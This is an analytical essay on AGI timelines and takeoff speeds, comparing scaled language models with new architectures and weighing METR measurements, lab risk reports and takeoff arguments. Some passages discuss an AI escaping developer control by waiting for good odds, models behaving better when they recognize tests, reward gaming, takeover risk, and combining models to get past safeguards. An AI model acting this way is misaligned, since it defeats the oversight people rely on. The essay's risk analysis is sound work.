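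The 25% follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between the two advances. Let *u* be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The whole gap is then *t*/*u* years long. The next advance arrives within *s* years if *t*/*u* is no more than *t* + *s*, which means that *u* must be at least *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of that is

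1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*)

With *t* = 9 and *s* = 3, it is 3/12, or 25%. The table applies the same formula to three landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| The multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 | 5% | 8% | 14% |

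The formula's result depends heavily on the choice of landmark. Alexander's list also includes the step-by-step reasoning models of 2024, and if an advance of that size were enough, the formula would give a 60% chance within three years. His choice of the transformer is a fair reading of LeCun and Marcus, who usually say that the field went wrong with language models, but nobody knows how large the missing idea is.

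The formula also uses only the time since the latest advance and ignores how often earlier ones came. Alexander's list has two advances at least as large as the transformer in the 59 years after 1967. At that average rate, the chance of another within three years would be about 10%. He could reply that AI now has far more researchers than for most of that period. He argues that a field's growth usually offsets new discoveries getting harder, and that AI's exceptional growth should make his estimate too cautious. A chance between 10% and 25% seems reasonable for an advance of this size.

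A larger problem is that an advance as important as the transformer might not supply what language models lack. If one in three did, the 25% chance would fall to about 8%. Developers would also need time to turn the idea into a working general AI. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Researchers spent some of that time learning how to train and use the new networks, though Alexander thinks most of it went into scaling up, which wouldn't be necessary again because the data centres already exist. If the next idea needs only two years of development, it has to appear within one year to produce general AI within three. The chance of that is 10%, or about 3% if one such advance in three supplies what language models lack.

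However, the next advance may already exist in a paper that hardly anyone has noticed, since few people in 2017 could have known how important the transformer would become. If scaling stalls, Alexander expects AI companies to have several such proposals available, try them all, find one that works within a few months, and continue at the old pace. That seems optimistic, because neural networks went more than 40 years between the second and third landmarks on his list, though researchers then had far less computing power.

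Alexander's argument shows that a new paradigm need not be decades away, but if today's methods can produce general AI, they could still do so before a new paradigm arrives.

### A race with invented numbers

A simple model shows how the answer depends on timing. Suppose there is a 60% chance that scaling, with ordinary improvements, can produce general AI at all. If it can, general AI arrives this way at a steady rate of 0.15 a year, which means a chance of about 14% in any year. Separately, a new architecture capable of general AI arrives at a rate of 0.05 a year. These numbers are for illustration and don't come from data.

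If scaling can work, it gets there first with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. Overall, it gets there first 0.6 × 75% = 45% of the time, so the new architecture is slightly more likely to do so, although the balance changes over time.

| General AI arrives | Scaling first | New architecture first | Scaling's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 28.4% | 18.3% | 61% |
| In 5 to 10 years | 10.5% | 10.4% | 50% |
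| In 10 to 20 years | 5.3% | 11.3% | 32% |
| Later | 0.8% | 15.0% | 5% |

Scaling produces 61% of the general AIs that arrive in the first five years because, if it works, it works relatively quickly. A new architecture can get there first at any time, and always does when scaling cannot work. Those cases take 20 years on average, so they make up more of the later rows. If five years pass without general AI, the chance that scaling can work falls from 60% to 41%, and after ten years it is 25%.

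So a person could consistently believe that a new architecture will probably produce the first general AI and that, if general AI arrives by 2031, it will probably be a scaled language model. This helps explain why the two camps often talk past each other. Forecasters concerned with the next few years are thinking mostly about the first row, and many critics about a much longer period.

Different assumptions can reverse the result. Someone who agrees with the majority in the AAAI survey might put the chance that scaling can work at 20%, which would reduce scaling's share of early arrivals to 31%. Alexander's 25% chance within three years corresponds to a rate of about 0.096 a year. If every advance of that size led straight to general AI, scaling's share would be 45%, but if only one in three did, it would be 71%. The model also uses constant rates, but growth in compute will probably slow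 around the end of the decade, so scaling's chances are likely to be concentrated in the early years.

### Money and incentives

Most of the money goes into scaling language models. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Cyc, a hand-built store of knowledge and the most ambitious designed alternative of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. But current spending isn't independent evidence that scaling will get there sooner. The review points out that companies may spend because they fear falling behind a competitor, and that those that spend the most often make the boldest predictions.

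Several well-known researchers have left large companies to pursue other approaches. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and has since argued that AI is returning to an age of research after an age of scaling. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left Google to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google and co-founded Sakana AI, which experiments with other kinds of neural network.

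Their budgets are small by comparison. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, and LeCun's AMI Labs has raised about $1 billion. The total is little more than 1% of what the four large companies spend on infrastructure in one year. A fair comparison would include the research on alternatives inside those companies, but they don't publish how much they do.

Commercial incentives widen language models' lead. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and this income pays for the next language model. A new architecture has to beat language models at something before it can earn much, and they are already good at many things. François Chollet has argued that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because it ended the open publication of leading research and drew attention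 away from everything except language models.

Money may matter less for finding an idea than for developing it. Byrnes thinks that progress towards his kind of AGI depends on researchers who test small models and publish the results, which costs very little. The AAAI survey suggests that many academics doubt the current approach and might look for another. If one of them succeeds, the large companies can use their existing chips and engineers to develop the idea. Their spending therefore helps scaling now and could also make a rival idea useful sooner, if it runs well on the same hardware.

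### A human lifetime of computation

Cheap computing also favours the search for alternatives. A reader of Byrnes's essay estimated that a human lifetime of computation, which is enough for a brain to learn everything an adult knows, cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 within five years. If general AI becomes likely once researchers can afford many experiments on that scale, they are entering that period now.

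A company with $1 billion could pay for 5,000 such training runs at $200,000 each. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 would cover 250,000. A researcher with an unusual idea no longer needs to persuade a large company to fund a full-sized test.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, training GPT-3 in 2020 took about as much computation as that lifetime estimate, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so large companies have been able to afford it for at least six years without finding a brain-like algorithm. Estimates of the brain's computation also vary by orders of magnitude, and researchers with enough computation still have to work out what to compute. The reader who made the argument thought that such reasons alone shouldn't raise the chance of general AI within ten years above about 25%. That is still a serious possibility, especially since a new method could also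 build on what language models have learned.

### Could language models find the next architecture?

The two paths may not be separate competitors, because language models might discover the architecture that replaces them. According to Sarma and colleagues, some sceptics think today's systems lack the creativity to do this, so people would have to make the breakthrough themselves.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of the necessary skill in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 language models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or training a small model. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip. They also gave 24 human experts the same budget and coding agent, and compared the models with the best expert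 attempt at each problem.

The main score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

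Originality matters more than efficiency for the next architecture. Jaffe and Sherburn had another language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions adjusted a known recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, and "modified" ones changed the structure of a part. To count as "invented", a submission had to contain a structural part that didn't exist in the literature. None of the submissions met that standard, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

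That seems to support Byrnes, who expects language models to help find the next paradigm only in the way other research tools do. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. So the study can't show that people are more inventive than models under these conditions. Combining known methods is probably the sensible strategy for anyone with so little time and a clear score to improve.

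A new architecture would also have trouble scoring well on the test. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40 hours on an H100 gives at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the lifetime estimate. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and a successor's might not show up in such a small experiment. The test could also miss rare inventions. If one submission in 10,000 contained an important new idea, a sample of 540 would probably include none. At $282 a run, 10,000 runs would cost less than $3 million, but recognizing the good idea among thousands of bad ones could be the harder part.

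The models still look weak at recognition. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. When the scoring method was hidden on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Real research on architectures has no ready-made score, and researchers must also decide which problems are worth solving. The study didn't test how well models choose problems, because it gave every model a fixed one.

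The mathematical results of 2026, such as the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, are better evidence of originality. But checking a proof by computer takes little computation, whereas testing an architecture may take a large training run. So language models will probably speed up the search for new architectures by running many more experiments, even if people still supply the most original ideas for a while.

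Byrnes also replies that even if language models do find the new paradigm, he isn't sure it matters for his purposes, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards. But it does affect which path gets there first and how soon. Suppose that, in the invented model above, help from language models triples the arrival rate of a new architecture from the third year onwards. Scaling's share of arrivals in the first five years then falls from 61% to 44%, and the chance that general AI arrives by either path in that time rises from 47% to 61%.

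## How quickly could dangerous capabilities appear if scaling gets there first?

If a scaled language model becomes the first general AI, people should get some warning. The largest training runs take months and need chips and electricity that only a few companies can afford, so governments can find these runs and write rules based on training compute. Developers can test a model before its training ends, and each release gives outsiders a rough preview of the next.

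The record up to 2025 fits this picture. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments that a huge increase in reinforcement learning would make progress very fast that year. By August, several companies had also finished training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. But in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

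Results from 2026 are less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 than its predecessor, which was released only a few months earlier and tested in the same scaffold. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may see warning signs months after the developer does.

### Slow takeoff, measured by world output

Paul Christiano, who described prosaic AGI in 2016, also gave the best-known definition of a slow, or gradual, takeoff. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. He expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before anyone built a very powerful one.

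Even this "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles in four years, would take growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and called one that lasts months or years "moderate". History gives Christiano's view some support. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another in the six thousand years before that, but none since.

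Economic output may still give little warning, because AI can improve steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of world output and grows eightfold every year while the rest stays constant. World output then rises by 0.7% in the first year, 6% in the second, 42% in the third and 237% in the fourth. By Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff, although AI itself grew at a constant rate. Growth that fast is unlikely to last four years, but in this example someone watching only economic statistics would have about a year's notice.

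Tom Davidson, who built a detailed compute-based model of takeoff, also expected progress to be continuous and fast. According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he estimated that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become clearly superhuman within another year.

### How long a task can models finish?

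METR's measurements give an earlier signal than economic output. METR times skilled programmers and engineers on a set of tasks. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

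| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About a work week |

The Astra figure comes from a new set of tasks that METR introduced in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt had put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the current rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, so a 40-hour horizon would reach 400 hours in late 2027 and 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, in late 2028. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a return to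 a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending, but the slowdown hasn't happened yet.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough to test it. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

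How much a tenfold increase in task length represents depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These easier gains may have exaggerated some of the earlier progress, but they can't explain the faster doubling since early 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

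A bigger limitation is that software can check most of METR's tasks automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have still improved at this work. METR rated those from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. OpenAI also found that its models do worse on real assignments from its employees than on METR's older tasks.

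Agents could move quickly from two-week tasks to very long ones, to the extent that they can divide the work among themselves, which the chart doesn't capture. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she had already decided that this was much too low. She also noted that a one-hour task is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas teams routinely divide up a year-long project. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others and keep projects of any size moving. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because someone still needs to understand the whole project.

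### A hundred steps

Errors compound in an attack as they do in other long jobs. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it turns a multi-step attack that usually fails into one that usually works. Real agents can correct some mistakes, which raises their overall success rates but leaves the same steep rise as per-step reliability improves.

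The danger also depends on whether the attacker can try again. With 98% reliability, one attempt has a 13% chance of succeeding, but 20 independent attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success. A criminal who sends out thousands of attacks can use a model that fails most of the time, and its failures would give defenders some warning. An AI trying to escape its developers' control might get only one attempt. If it could judge its own odds, it would have a reason to wait until they were good, and nobody would see the failures that normally come before a success.

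### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have, which they called emergent. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted the jump by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

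Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Arithmetic answers had earned credit only if every digit was right. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

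Schaeffer's team made a good case that the networks don't usually change abruptly, which is encouraging for forecasters. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety, because a model that completes most of the steps in a dangerous task may cause no harm until it can complete them all. Partial credit gives a warning only if someone has worked out which steps the task requires, tested them separately and noticed the trend, and for many dangers nobody has a complete list of the steps.

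### Finding software flaws, 2025 to 2026

Models' ability to find and exploit software flaws shows how unevenly dangerous capabilities can increase. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether language models could find a flaw he knew about in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. He gave each model the relevant code 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found the flaw, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it 3 times and OpenAI's o3 found it 8 times. While reading o3's answers, Heelan noticed that it had also found a serious flaw that nobody had reported.

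An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write a program that exploits it. Anthropic tested its models on this step using flaws in the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, produced 181. Genewein and colleagues note that later in the year OpenAI's system found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux that would let a user with limited access take control of a machine. It confirmed each flaw and drafted a repair without human help.

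After improving gradually, models went in about two months from almost never producing working exploits to producing them routinely. An all-or-nothing test probably exaggerated the change in the underlying ability, but an attacker would have cared about the working exploits. The warning did some good, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected companies, which could repair their software first. This worked because the developer ran the right test and chose to act on the result, and a rival with a similar model might have done neither.

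### Bostrom's formula

The measurements so far describe progress that people mostly drive. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what happens when AI contributes to its own improvement. He proposed that

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

He called the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". The effort includes skilled research by people and AI. Once AI does most of the research, a more capable system also applies more effort, so the outcome depends on how the difficulty changes.

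Suppose AI does all the research, and the research effort is proportional to the AI's ability. Ability starts at 1 and initially improves at a rate of 1 per year.

| As ability rises, the difficulty… | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Stays the same | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Falls in proportion | 2 | 10 | No finite answer |

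If the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, progress is steady, and AI's contribution only keeps it from slowing down. If the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If each doubling of ability halves the difficulty, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula gives an infinite result after exactly one year. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and practical limits to slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, though nobody knows at what point.

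The formula helps organize the argument but can't settle it. Researchers have no agreed unit for intelligence, and they can measure the difficulty only by watching how much progress a given amount of effort produces.

### AI that does AI research

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company trains language models to do AI research. In early 2026, the models make the company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone. The speedup rises to 3 times in January 2027, 4 times in March and about 50 times in September. By then, 300,000 copies of a model are working at 50 times human speed, and superintelligence arrives before the end of the year.

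The early acceleration in the scenario needs only language models that are good at programming and running experiments, not a new architecture. These models then discover major improvements, including a way to reason in something richer than text. If events went this way, scaling would have produced AI researchers that then created a new design, all within a few months.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly elevenfold a year, with algorithms supplying a factor of 3. If AI made algorithmic progress three times as fast, that factor would become 3³, or 27, and effective compute would grow about a hundredfold a year, nearly two years of progress at the current rate. Even if companies bought no better or additional chips, algorithms alone would produce 27-fold growth, more than hardware, investment and algorithms together produce now. Chip regulations and shortages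 would therefore slow AI less than people expect.

The number of researchers could also rise very quickly. People take decades to train, but a company with one AI researcher can run copies of it on all its chips. Cotra and Piper suggest in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a company whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

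### Would research keep up?

The most direct objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A hundred thousand new researchers sharing the same supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting. *AI 2027* allows for this, which is why its enormous workforce makes progress only 50 times faster. Better researchers can partly make up for the shortage by choosing better experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. But some methods can be shown to work only in large training runs, which need many chips however well researchers choose their experiments.

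Ramez Naam (2026) argues against a runaway process in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas become harder to find, and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up their current pace. He also doubts that large teams of agents can solve much harder problems.

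In a simple model, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another *g* times as large, which produces another, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − *g*) times the original improvement. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, as he estimates, *g* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11 to 25%. The total is twice the original improvement when *g* is 0.5 and ten times when it is 0.9. When *g* reaches 1, the improvements continue without outside help.

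Most of the effect therefore comes just before the loop becomes self-sustaining, so a weak loop today is only limited comfort. *g* could rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall as the easy discoveries run out. Naam warns that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

Six weeks after his essay, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators with extensive access to the company examined how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Newsroom America, they found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. That is close to the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the speed-up passes 2x around the end of 2026. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several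 plausible interpretations.

Doubling the speed of research permanently would bring ten years of progress in five, which would be serious but would not prove Naam wrong. Progress would run away only if each improvement kept raising the speed further. Noah Smith, who published the essay, is undecided about whether that will happen, but he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects before long either way. That expectation is more relevant to dangers such as automated hacking, which require only that ordinary progress continue.

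### What laboratories' tests can detect

The case for a gradual arrival depends on someone noticing when a model becomes dangerous. Developers check whether a model could cause a catastrophe and whether it might try to.

Evaluators are running out of tasks hard enough to test AI models. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks in June, the results fitted the existing trend but could not be used to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

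Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If experts with access to a company's private data can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, the warning may not lead anyone to act in time.

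Testing what a model might try to do is even harder. If a model would do something catastrophic in one out of every 10,000 situations of a certain kind, a thousand tests would have less than a 10% chance of revealing this, while a million uses would produce about a hundred cases. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its report, along with the risk that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Between its February and August reports, the company raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

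Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation might have found stronger safeguards or more problems.

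Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement. A model that is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm becomes less safe with every increase in scale, unless safeguards improve at least as quickly. With horizons growing tenfold a year, a rating based on July's models could be out of date within months.

Christiano has become much more worried about the near future. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. "High" is not a probability, and other experts would give a lower figure. This danger could grow out of today's training methods without a sudden leap in ability. It could also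 arrive before the economic signal in his own definition of slow takeoff, a doubling of world output in four years. That would take growth of about 19% a year, and nothing like that has begun.

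## How quickly could dangerous capabilities appear if a new architecture gets there first?

A new architecture would probably give less warning than scaling, but how much less depends on what is new about it. It might be a better scaffold, meaning software built around language models that are already released, or it might be a learning algorithm that replaces language models. Developers improve scaffolds all the time, so forecasters can judge from past improvements. Nobody has yet seen a learning algorithm replace language models, so forecasts of that change rest mostly on argument.

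### Better scaffolds for released models

Improving a scaffold doesn't require training a model, so a programmer can change some instructions or add a memory file, run the agent on a set of tasks, and have a new score the same day. Anyone can do this with an account at an AI company or with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download.

A scaffold that improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would is equivalent to about a year's growth in the compute used for the largest models. One that matches a twentyfold increase is equivalent to nearly two years' growth. Davidson and colleagues found gains of this size in 2023, but a typical scaffold today probably adds less.

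Safety tests can miss a jump like this because developers test a model with the scaffolds that exist at the time. Suppose a model fails a hacking test because its context window fills up and it loses track of which machines it has tried. The testers record that it can't do the task. If memory was the only obstacle, a better memory system could raise the score from zero to nearly perfect without changing the model. Testers can partly guard against this by reading the failed attempts. A model that understood the flaw it had to exploit but then lost track of its work may be very close to succeeding, unlike one that never understood the flaw.

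Combining models creates a similar problem. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people could get harmful results by combining two models that each looked safe alone. A strong model with good safeguards did the difficult but harmless parts of a job, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards did the rest. One pair successfully wrote code with security holes 43% of the time, while neither model did so more than 3% of the time alone.

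However, rearranging models won't supply an ability that none of them has. Elaborate scaffolds also cost more to run, so a criminal who can afford 1,000 attempts with a simple agent can afford only ten with one that uses a hundred times as much computation. And because so many people look for better scaffolds, large gains tend to become public quickly. About four months after ARC-AGI-3 came out, Zeng and colleagues published a scaffold that nearly completed its public games. Once a gain is public, a company that hosts its own model can repeat its safety tests and restrict access if necessary. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer has to leave a bigger safety margin for scaffolds that don't exist yet.

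### Hanson and Yudkowsky on deep insights

Long before large language models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how suddenly a new kind of AI could overtake everything else. They debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. They debated it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

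Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how to think could make an enormous difference. In his view, a team that found one could build an AI that would find the next one faster than all its competitors combined. The AI would rebuild itself around each discovery until it was far better at thinking than anyone else. This sudden rise became known as "foom".

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson agreed that if powerful insights of this kind were waiting to be found, an AI might go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within weeks. But he thought such insights were rare. In his view, intelligence consists mainly of a huge stock of specific knowledge and small methods, and no single team could collect enough of it to take over the world in a few weeks.

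Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what human history shows. People have dominated the planet with brains much like those of chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that a small change in design can have an enormous effect. Hanson credited culture. He argued that language let people pass on discoveries, and that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, so a small difference in ability could have led to a huge difference in results. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the invention of science led to progress in many fields at once. Hanson replied that science required enough people in contact with one another, but no change to the brain.

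Hanson also pointed to research suggesting that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He thought that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. The audience at Jane Street favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

Neither Yudkowsky's view nor Hanson's fits language models completely. In their debate, Hanson praised Cyc, a hand-built store of knowledge, in a post called "I Heart Cyc". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was obviously right to dismiss Cyc, since today's best systems don't need its knowledge. By 2011, Hanson himself accepted that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind. But content turned out to be essential, as Hanson said, even though a simple, general algorithm could collect it. Transformers needed trillions of tokens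 of training data to acquire their knowledge, and no team went from obscurity to dominance in a few weeks.

This makes Hanson's argument less reassuring about the next algorithm. Much of the content he had in mind is now on the internet, so a fast learner could read it instead of rediscovering it.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that a new AI paradigm could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence before most people have heard of it. His argument for this rapid takeoff, or "foom", doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

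| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI needs about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute | Byrnes's estimate of how much the brain computes |
| Getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence takes 0 to 30 person-years of research | Intelligence has a fairly simple core, and the system doesn't learn by copying people |
| This stretch lasts 0 to 2 years | Little research is left, and training runs are short |
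| Developers hardly use the system before it is superintelligent | The stretch is short, and low costs remove the need for early revenue |
| Takeoff is sharp even if AI does no AI research | Little research is left |
| Tens of thousands of groups could train such a system | Training is cheap, and the method is public |

Thirty person-years is 15 researchers working for two years. Byrnes says *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gain in ability. His 30-person-year estimate covers only the last part of the work, starting when the new method first does something impressive that language models can't. He expects the earlier part to be long and difficult.

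Byrnes's main reason is that a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Language models became useful early because they could imitate what people had written. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then took very little more. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would keep a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent but still let it do impressive intellectual work. Once the system worked at all, developers could make it bigger, run it faster and merge what different copies had learned.

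If Byrnes is right about compute, training wouldn't take long either. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could do a thousandth of that in 23 days. Byrnes suggests training would take a couple of weeks, and he doesn't rule out a system going from unimpressive to superintelligent in a single run.

He expects little or no use of the system before then, even inside the company that builds it. Engineers would do better to spend their time building a much stronger version than preparing the current one for customers. Developers might also hold the system back over safety or ethical concerns, or because they were still working out what it could do. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's.

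In this account, a sharp takeoff doesn't require self-improvement. The difficulty of improving the system, one of the terms in Bostrom's formula, is low, so ordinary human effort would be enough. An AI that was good at research would shorten the process further, but most of the jump would already have happened by then.

Such a system would be hard to test for dangerous abilities because it would keep learning. Byrnes gives the example of a superintelligence that has never come across cryptocurrency. It might fail a test on the subject, spend a day reading and experimenting, and then understand it better than any human expert. A safety test would measure what the system knew that day, which might be a poor predictor of what it could do a week later.

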